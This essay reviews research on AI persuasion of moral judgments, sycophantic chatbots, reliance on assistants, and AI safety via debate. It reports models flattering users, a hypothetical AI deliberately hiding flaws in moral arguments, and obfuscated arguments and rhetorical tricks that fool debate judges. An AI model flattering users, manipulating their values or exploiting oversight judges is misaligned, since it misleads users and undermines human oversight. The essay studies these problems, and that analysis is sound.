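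The third experiment suggests that even if people ignored the source, they did not carefully weigh the reasons. Landes and colleagues gave 663 people a recommendation to choose the selfish option, followed by good reasons, absurd reasons or a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The recommendation with the neutral restatement moved people about 7 points towards selfishness, and good reasons made it no more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as the possibility that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people checked the advice for obvious faults and, if it seemed good enough, went along with it.

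This result and the finding that AI persuades by making many claims could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Participants could have thought of everything in four sentences about a laptop themselves, whereas a long conversation about policy can tell them much that is new. Both results may also occur because people judge a case by whether it looks well supported and seldom examine the support. Neither result is encouraging for moral reflection, which is supposed to involve examining the support.

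Landes and colleagues measured judgments only right after the advice, so their experiments can't show whether the changes lasted. Two other experiments included a follow-up after about two weeks.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, and the other as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their results. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 again alone.

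The researchers scored the answers using a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces the best overall result, so the two moral theories disagree. In the other ten, the harm outweighs the benefit, and both theories reject the act. A person's utilitarian score U is usually calculated as the share of harmful acts they reject when the theories agree minus the share they reject when the theories disagree. Their deontological score D is the share they reject when the theories disagree, divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects nine of ten acts when the theories agree and five of ten when they disagree has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

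Each chatbot raised the score that matched its theory and left the other score roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the group with the deontological chatbot had D scores 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group's, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot had U scores 0.98 standard deviations higher. Two weeks later, these gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay", which understates the roughly 40% drop in the D gap.

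Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested only 53 people, all recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a 9-point scale. One chatbot then tried to change their ratings of four acts, while a second discussed non-moral matters for four others. Where participants had been lenient, the first chatbot argued for strictness, and their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Where they had been strict, it argued for leniency, and the average fell from about 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still present two weeks later.

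The design makes these numbers hard to interpret. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people rate the same thing twice. The control cases averaged about 5.4, so their average would have stayed the same even if individual extreme ratings were drifting. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. They also conclude from participants' rating both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing that participants were unaware of the influence, but people can easily notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person just as much.

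### Verdicts or values?

The titles of both papers suggest more than a change of verdict. But people can change their verdict on a case without changing any of their values. They might notice a feature they had missed, or decide that the adviser probably knows best. If a value has changed, the change should also affect cases that nobody discussed, and it should last after the person hears the other side.

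Process dissociation doesn't settle the question, because its two scores only summarize 20 verdicts. If the person in the example above came to accept two more of the harmful acts that produce the best result, U would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, whatever their reason. Participants also faced the same 20 dilemmas each time. Lyu and colleagues chose a two-week gap partly to reduce the role of memory, but anyone who remembered their earlier verdicts may have repeated them.

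Their second experiment is more informative on this point. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the chatbots or to no chatbot and, after the dilemmas, asked them about 11 new policies that the conversations hadn't covered. They estimated that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's D scores, made them less willing to vote for each policy. The policies included wider abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and harsher interrogation of terrorists, so the effect doesn't look like a shift to the left or right. Lyu and colleagues think people who had become more wary of doing harm preferred to leave existing policies alone.

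This is the best evidence so far that a conversation about one set of moral cases can change people's views on other questions, but it isn't conclusive. Lyu and colleagues estimated how the chatbot changed D scores and how D scores relate to policy views, and the second link is a correlation that might have other causes. People answered the policy questions in the same session, so nobody knows whether the wider effect lasted even a day. The utilitarian chatbot raised U scores, but the researchers found no resulting change in policy views. They had expected this, since people who care about results can still disagree about what the results will be.

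To check for wider effects, Teng and colleagues also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. If people had really come to think an act less wrong, they would probably want a lighter punishment. The overall effect on punishment was modest at first and had disappeared after two weeks. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind of judgment and that the chatbot never argued about it. That's reasonable, but it also means the experiment measured ratings of particular acts, and "moral values" is too broad a term for those.

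*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military decisions, found that advice shifted people's choices temporarily. People often moved back towards their original preferences when they received different advice. Its authors think isolated recommendations are unlikely to change anyone's moral priorities permanently.

Some evidence suggests that AI can change more general habits of mind. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI-led reflective conversation raised people's general intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, and among 400 people it had not detectably faded after two weeks. Intellectual humility isn't a moral view, but it affects how people handle moral views. More of it would usually help Ann,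 though it might also help Ben if he wanted her to doubt a conviction that she had good reason to hold.

### Getting people to listen

Sceptics accept most of these results but doubt that they matter much outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (November 2026), subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen", Tadepalli agrees that AI is better than human experts on paper but denies that this has turned into persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues more cautiously that turning the ability into influence may be harder than having it.

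Hackenburg and colleagues make much of the case for this themselves. Their participants were volunteers who were paid about £12 an hour to exchange messages at length. Few people would spend 14 minutes talking to a stranger's chatbot unpaid. Platforms can also block automated persuaders. And the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the results don't show that AI could persuade people better than a friend or family doctor could.

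Field evidence is consistent with this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a set of 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, which found small effects regardless of message or audience. They also note that digital content varies far more in reach than in persuasiveness, so a campaign may gain more from reaching more people than from arguing better. In the election studies that Vanguard describes, chatbots moved opposition voters by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland, and about one in ten said they would now vote differently. But the participants were again online gig workers in a study, and David Rand, a senior author, cautions that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

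There is little evidence that people discount what they know comes from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, and participants in the election studies knew in advance that they would be talking to AI.

In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan think the main risk may lie more in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content than in how persuasive any single message is. A network of accounts can make a view look widely held even if each post convinces hardly anyone. They mention an operation linked to China that used AI to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum, though this doesn't show that the posts changed many minds.

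The sceptical case is strongest for elections, where a campaign has to reach millions of people who aren't interested. It is weaker for moral reflection, because people who are trying to work out what they value have to look for arguments, and many will look for them in conversations with AI. Ann might happily spend whole evenings on the question of animals, but Ben would still have the difficulty of getting her to use his AI, or at least to encounter its arguments.

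### Years of conversation and stronger systems

All of these experiments involved a short period of contact. Earlier studies had mostly measured attitudes right after a single conversation, so *Talk2AI* (2026) built a dataset in which each person discussed one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with one of four AI models over four weeks. Even four weeks is very short compared with a deferral period that might last a decade or a generation.

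Nobody knows whether the effects of many conversations add up. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 percentage points and these shifts accumulated, ten conversations would move a person by 19 points. But people might stop responding to arguments they have heard before, or meet opposing arguments between conversations. Frequent conversations could matter even if their effects don't accumulate, since a person who talks to the same persuader every week never has ten months to drift back. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test repeated conversations.

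We can't infer much from these results about more capable systems either. Both Lyu and colleagues and Landes and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was already old when their papers appeared. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, but if their advantage came from producing more claims, it can't grow forever, because people can only read so fast. Past that point, a stronger system would have to choose its claims better. It might learn over months which considerations move a particular person, as Ben's AI did with Ann, but none of these experiments gave an AI system that opportunity.

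To measure how ten years of conversation with AI affects people's values, researchers would also need a comparison group who had spent those years without it. Such people may be hard to find, and their values would probably differ from everyone else's to begin with.

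## Could a person's own well-meaning AI distort their moral thinking?

Most of the chatbots in those experiments had instructions to push people in some direction. Suppose Ann's own assistant has no such instructions and sincerely tries to help her think about animals, and Ben leaves her alone. Her thinking could still go wrong. The assistant might have learned to agree with her, or it might find a mistaken argument that convinces them both. She might also come to rely on it so heavily that she can no longer tell whether her thinking has gone wrong.

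### Trained to please

After a language model has learned from a large amount of text, its developer usually trains it further on human feedback. People compare or rate answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which answers they will like, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the language model. *Who's in Charge?* points out that most of this feedback captures short-term preferences. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the training will encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them or confirms what they already think.

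In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, yet on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one example from the study, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

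Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had blamed and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

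| Experiment | Feeling in the right (sycophantic minus critical) | Willingness to repair (sycophantic minus critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each gap may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. (The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.) Nobody knows who was at fault in the live conversations, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. But the sycophantic chatbot was built to endorse people, so the confidence it gave them was weak evidence that they were right.

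Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% better, and often described the chatbots that had echoed them as "objective" or "fair". When the researchers labelled a reply as AI-written, people trusted it less, but it affected their judgments about as much.

A sycophantic assistant would strengthen whatever hunch about animals Ann started with, and her neighbour's assistant would do the same for the opposite hunch. This is a failure of intent alignment, because Ann wants the right answer and the assistant gives her an agreeable one. But it is hard to catch, because Ann would say she was satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred replies that carried this risk.

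### Advice from a chatbot with no fixed opinion

An assistant could also influence Ann's moral judgment without flattering her. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT had no agenda and arguably no opinion, but its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, even though the questions differed only in wording.

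The researchers showed these answers to people who then judged a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, they can push a stranger into its path. The advice changed people's verdicts in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge version.

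Eighty percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so many participants must have been wrong about its influence on them. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice. The analysis covers the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

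Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) ran a follow-up experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, to test whether it was ChatGPT's arguments that had influenced people's moral judgments. They gave 1,269 people the bridge problem and deleted the argument from half of the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation. They also presented half of the advice as coming from an unnamed moral adviser.

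| Adviser | Argument included? | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of one. Landes and colleagues similarly found that good reasons added nothing to a bare recommendation about everyday conflicts. The trolley experiment had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how much each recommendation changed people's judgments. The dilemma was also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by answering carelessly.

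In two studies with 1,925 participants, reported in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as expert advice did. It had less effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People with a stronger fear of making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by both kinds of adviser. If this also holds for longer reflection, people like Ann, who postpone a moral question because they are afraid of getting it wrong, could be unusually easy to sway.

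### Questions that human judgment wasn't trained for

These results concern cases that people can picture, while Wei Dai's comparison of human values to machine-learning systems is mostly about stranger ones. People's moral reactions developed in a narrow range of situations, much as a program that labels pictures learns from a limited set of photographs. Such a program can fail on a familiar picture that somebody has altered slightly, known as an adversarial example. The comparison led Dai to suspect that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly almost everywhere around it. He had previously assumed that people have something like software bugs, which appear only in rare cases.

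He gives the example of someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the person shut the game down? Does it help to save it first, with no intention of ever resuming it? What if an identical copy is running on another computer? Gut reactions are little use in answering these questions. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

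An assistant could lead Ann towards such failures just by trying to discover what she really wants. Suppose it describes a thousand possible futures for animals and keeps the one she likes best. Her rating of each future reflects its merit plus some error. If all thousand were equally good, the winner would be the one she overrated most. With independent, normally distributed errors, she would overrate it by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, compared with about 1.5 if the assistant had shown her only ten. The search still helps if the futures' merits vary much more than her errors do. But her errors are likely to be largest for the strangest futures, and a thorough search will find many of them.

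One objection is that Ann's values are the standard here, so it makes no sense to call them wrong. Dai has no formal answer, but he points out that some values seem more arbitrary than others, and that nobody would feel bound by a preference caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain. A nearly random reaction to a very unfamiliar situation seems to him more like that preference than like a considered value, and he sees no reason to build a future around it.

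Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seems. He agreed that people's quick value judgments would be "horribly wrong" in unfamiliar environments. But he argued that people can also reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know, so they should be able to notice when a case is outside their experience. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, while image classifiers fail on images very close to their training images.

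Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct conclusions, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he thought it could go wrong for long periods first, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people reason well enough to get there. Reasoning can also have adversarial examples, which are extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. Intuition sometimes catches these, as when someone recoils from a grand theory that calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai came to see intuition and reasoning as checks on each other. These checks fail when both err in the same direction, as they do in wishful thinking, or when a person is confident enough in one to override the other.

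The experiments on advice count a little against Shah. Participants could reason explicitly, but most apparently accepted a recommendation without much reasoning. Ikeda found resistance in decisions based on negative emotions, which is at least consistent with gut reactions acting as a check. But a five-minute online survey is weak evidence about what someone could notice in a year of careful thought.

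Paul Christiano agreed with Dai that there are inputs on which people behave badly, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. He doubted that the comparison with machine learning helps much, because the remedies are so different. A developer who finds pictures that fool a program can add them to the training data with the right labels, but nobody has the right labels for Ann's judgments about animals. Christiano's suggestions don't require anyone to know the correct values beforehand. He proposed studying which pressures corrupt people's values and building AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want. He also thought the designers of potentially manipulative technology could make a big difference by choosing its default settings well.

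Dai points out, though, that in the meantime the assistant may face choices it can't settle itself and doesn't know how to put to Ann without the risk of influencing her. If it is very cautious, it will do nothing or make a long series of poor decisions that merely seem safe. If it isn't cautious enough, it might corrupt her values while trying hard not to.

### Arguments that nobody can check

Suppose a person's AI assistant has found a new moral argument about animals and sincerely believes it. Other people can check each step of a mathematical proof, and building a bridge tests its design, but a moral argument has no comparable test. An aligned AI that was both mistaken and extremely persuasive could therefore convince nearly everyone. The danger is greater if most people consult the same few models, because they will then hear the same mistake. People often find their errors by arguing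 with someone who doesn't share them, and fewer such people would be left.

Ordinary training methods could make this outcome more likely. The obvious way to make AI better at moral philosophy is to train it on arguments graded by professional philosophers, which rewards it for persuading them. This is much like training on user approval, except that philosophers are more demanding than most users. It rewards correct arguments only to the extent that philosophers can distinguish them from arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

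One idea for training an AI to favour correctness over persuasiveness is to ask it questions with known answers and penalise it whenever a grader approves a wrong answer. This would teach it that convincing someone of a falsehood is worse than failing to convince them. But the lesson might not carry over to moral questions, where nobody has known answers, and the AI might even learn to be careful only when someone can check. Records of which false arguments fooled the graders would also be a useful guide to fooling people, so it is unclear whether this training would reduce the danger or add to it. Formal proofs don't rely on graders, but they only help with some questions. For example, a proof might show that three of Ann's moral principles contradict one another without showing her which to give up.

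A recent note in *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical questions are and which ways of reasoning about them lead to right answers. With a good account of sound moral reasoning, people could judge an argument by its method even if they couldn't check its conclusion. Dai doubts that people can deal with all such problems without pausing AI development, perhaps for decades. He has also worried that AI will speed up intellectual work whose results are easy to verify, while philosophy falls behind.

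An honest mistake is easier to recover from than a deliberate deception, though. Ben's AI has a reason to hide the flaw in its argument, while Ann's assistant would try to find it and could spend years looking. This is reassuring if Ann does nothing irreversible in the meantime and the assistant can eventually see the flaw. It is much less reassuring if the training defect that produced the argument also keeps the assistant from noticing the flaw.

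### Leaving the thinking to the assistant

Ann would have some protection against all these errors as long as she could still reason well on her own. She might lose that ability if she always asks the assistant first. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, which seems harmless. But on its account, losing a skill is disempowering when the person needs it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them, or act on their values. Moral reasoning is clearly such a skill. The deferral period would be pointless if people ended it less able to answer the questions they had put off.

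For the paper, researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that kept users' identities private, and found evidence of heavy reliance. Some users had the AI write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent the messages almost unchanged. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A few users later regretted messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

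Even the most common severe risk, that a conversation would distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person later believed or did. They also can't tell whether these users had lost an ability or had never been confident about writing to someone they liked.

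Most experiments on moral advice are far too short to show whether AI weakens people's own moral reasoning. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, which is unusually long, but the findings about changed choices don't show whether the cadets became worse at reasoning on their own.

Good advice may encourage reliance more than bad advice does. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes an experiment in which people at first preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas, then in 47% once its quality was evident. Preferring good advice is sensible, but it could leave people out of practice at moral reasoning. Some scholars cited in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* therefore want artificial moral advisers to question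 people's assumptions instead of giving verdicts. Ann might benefit from an assistant like that, but she might also tire of its questions and switch to one that simply told her the answer.

### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers partly determine which kind of assistant she gets. Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how its general-access Claude models should think and behave. In its summary, *Claude's new constitution*, the company says its central aim is to make Claude "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. According to *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, the constitution mostly avoids taking sides on particular values, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed on political questions and lean towards giving balanced information.

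An assistant that followed this rule would give Ann all ten considerations when she asked about animals. But a good and wise agent might also have a view about animals, and it isn't obvious whether the agent should tell her. The constitution isn't neutral either. Its core values, such as privacy and people's right to self-determination, are typical of Western, rich and democratic societies, according to Lawfare.

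Lyu and colleagues think building any moral principles into an assistant is risky, because their deontological and utilitarian chatbots changed how people judged moral dilemmas. They call this "moral engineering" and note that it could result from a sincere attempt to make AI ethical. They ask whether assistants should instead adapt to each user's own ethical framework. An assistant that always reasons from what its user already believes could easily become sycophantic, though, even if this approach sounds more respectful.

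Developers can also train an assistant to stay out of a dispute. In their second paper, Krügel and colleagues reported that ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. They had warned earlier that this fix is limited, because everyday moral dilemmas are varied and subtle, and a chatbot may not recognise them.

The conversations analysed in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that this worry was justified. Claude sometimes acted as a moral judge of people it knew only from the user's account, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling the user what to do about the relationship, without first encouraging users to work out their own values. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distortion seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, don't know why,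 though the kinds of people who submit feedback may have changed.

Those conversations took place before Anthropic published its current constitution, so they can't show whether Claude follows it. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Anthropic has promised to be open about any ways its models depart from the document. Anthropic will have to look beyond user ratings to find the departures that matter for someone like Ann, because users tended to approve of the conversations that worried the researchers.

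## Are misleading moral arguments easier to make than to refute?

Anyone who tries to protect Ann's moral thinking, including her own assistant, will have to deal with bad arguments. If bad arguments take far less work to make than to refute, Ben could win by having his AI produce more of them than anyone can answer. The belief that attackers have this advantage rests on three ideas: attackers can measure their success more easily than defenders can, making a claim takes less work than checking it, and moral claims have no test that everyone accepts. Each idea is partly true, but they apply in different circumstances, and only the third is specific to morality.

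### Keeping score

When Wei Dai first wrote about AI corrupting human values, he pointed out that successful manipulation is easier to measure than successful defense against it. Ben's AI can measure its success by checking whether Ann now agrees with Ben or has started doing what he wants. It can try different approaches and see which work, and machine learning is very good at problems with this kind of feedback. Ann's assistant has the much vaguer goal of protecting her from manipulation while still letting good arguments change her mind, and nobody knows how to score that. Scoring it on how often she keeps her opinion would reward it for making her stubborn.

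Dai also noticed an imbalance between people who are sure of their values and people who aren't. Someone who is certain that animals count for nothing can tell their AI to block any message that might change their mind. Ann can't do this without giving up the chance to learn from other people. So the people who are still thinking are the easiest to attack, and the deferral period is meant for them.

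Ben's measurements are worse than they look, though, because he can only measure whether Ann agrees with him now. Most of the persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded, and Ann's agreement may fade too before she gives her AI an important instruction. Ben's AI also can't try a thousand approaches on Ann without her noticing, although it could practise on people like her.

### Three hours of checking

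Checking a claim usually takes longer than making it. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes. If each claim took five minutes to check, the listener would need about three hours. Few people would spend that long, especially if they had such a conversation every week.

But this calculation overstates the listener's work, since many claims don't matter to the conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, counted about 35 claims per conversation, but only 12 or 13 of them were concrete and bore on the belief in dispute. Checking those at five minutes each would take about an hour. The researchers had an AI system with web access rate all 95,707 statements in their first three experiments, rather than checking them by hand.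 AI has therefore made factual claims easier to check as well as easier to make, provided that people can trust the AI that does the checking.

Listeners can also check a sample of the claims. In the first of these experiments, about 26% of the relevant claims the AI made in favour of conspiracy theories were plainly false. If every conversation contained that share of falsehoods, someone who checked five claims at random would find at least one false claim about 79% of the time. Checking a sample therefore exposes a persuader who lies a lot fairly easily, but it is less likely to find the error in an argument where almost everything is right.

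### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Ben's AI gives Ann an argument with 1,000 steps, of which exactly one is wrong, and the conclusion depends on every step. If she checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check 950 steps, which would take about 79 hours at five minutes per step.

She could do much better with help from an opponent of Ben's AI. If the opponent can always say which half of the argument contains the flaw, Ann can discard the other half and ask again. Halving 1,000 steps ten times leaves about one, so after ten questions she has only a single step to check.

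*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that exposing a lie will be easier than defending one. The judge could then supervise systems that know far more than any person, because the judge would only have to assess the small point that decides the dispute.

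In theory, this can save a lot of human effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge reads which step the opponent chose and checks only that step. For a calculation made of *s* simple logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is 13 bits when *s* is 1,024. But the proof assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so the honest one can always find the error.

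Real debaters may not be able to refute a misleading argument, even when they know that part of it is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from arithmetic in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A quick test can show that a very large product of two secret primes isn't prime, but there is no known quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, split all the smaller numbers into ranges, and assert for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false. But the honest one can't say which, and if it picks a range anyway, the dishonest one can split that range again.

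Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In the 1,000-step case, an opponent who had to guess the right half each time would find the flawed step in about one in a thousand debates. In the rest, the judge would see a sound step and conclude that Ben's AI was right. The problem also arose outside arithmetic, in early experiments where people debated physics questions.

Ann can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument that an opponent calls flawed, because correct arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can claim that they contain a mistake somewhere. A correct argument and a flawed one then look the same to her, since in both cases one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably isn't, and every step she checks is fine. She also can't always ask for the whole argument in a form she could read. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*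 explains that the version a human could judge may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the version another AI could judge is short.

### What the newer proofs assume

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. One debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each claim is true, without finding the flaw. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it thinks is mistaken, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. This continues until they reach a claim a human can judge. The prover scores points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors.

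Suppose a dishonest prover offers five claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each claim an 80% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, the estimator will probably be off by only 4 points. The prover gains very little because it can't exploit the estimator's ignorance without knowing where the flaw is.

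Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this procedure. First, an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its own smaller claims and its argument is "stable". Second, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low, whether or not the argument is stable. The estimator needs not much more computing than the prover, but only if the prover breaks each claim into a few parts. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and about a billion for ten.

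An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The claim that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4, because quite a few of them would have to be wrong before the majority changed. An argument that needs all of its parts to be true is much less stable. If it has 50 parts, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, its conclusion could have a 50% chance of being wrong.

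When an honest prover can find only a delicate argument, the procedure rejects it. This is the safe choice if the main worry is being fooled, but it could hinder moral reflection. Some of the best moral arguments are delicate, because they start from a principle that someone already accepts and show in a few exact steps that it applies to a case the person had ignored. The results are also averages over many questions, so they concern whether training would reward debaters for honesty and don't guarantee that a judge will get any particular question right.

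The theory also treats the human's verdict on the last small claim as correct by definition. This seems reasonable if the claim is about which version of a program a company is running, but the verdict may be what is in doubt if the claim is that pain matters less in a creature that will not remember it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgment among the remaining problems.

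Even in mathematics, flaws can be hard to find. The main theorem in an earlier version of the same paper contained an error because the original definition of stability didn't work. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and fixed it. Once someone pointed it out, mathematicians could agree that it was an error, which is often not possible with a disputed premise about animals.

### Human judges of AI debates

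Experiments with people somewhat support the hope that an opponent helps. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim about the disease was true, talked to AI for three rounds, and judged it again. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time.

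Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a lone adviser. The adviser was more persuasive when it was right. When it argued against people's first judgments, 75% of those who had been wrong switched to the correct answer, but 51% of those who had been right still switched to the wrong one. These two figures come from different sessions, whose claims may have differed in difficulty, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate of how much being right helps.

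Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used newer AI debaters and less familiar topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. They designed the study so that about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser made no detectable difference. The improvement is large, but participants chose between only two answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined the votes of group members and gave more weight to confident people.

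AI judges were less reliable in the same experiments, where debate helped some models and hurt others. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. In panels of seven judges from five different models, judges in the minority were more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. This difference fits the worry that people who all consult the same few AI systems will have trouble correcting shared mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the AI judges also accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones.

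Rhetorical tricks that have nothing to do with the truth can also sway a human judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to include one such trick, such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or heavy use of whatever the judge had heard first. Among 369 participants, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. The researchers also kept only speeches that had swayed at least one AI judge beforehand, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

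These tricks are as useful to an honest debater as to a dishonest one. They give falsehood an advantage only if honest debaters refuse to use them, as many would. If both sides use them, the verdict depends more on rhetorical skill, which isn't much better for someone trying to find the truth.

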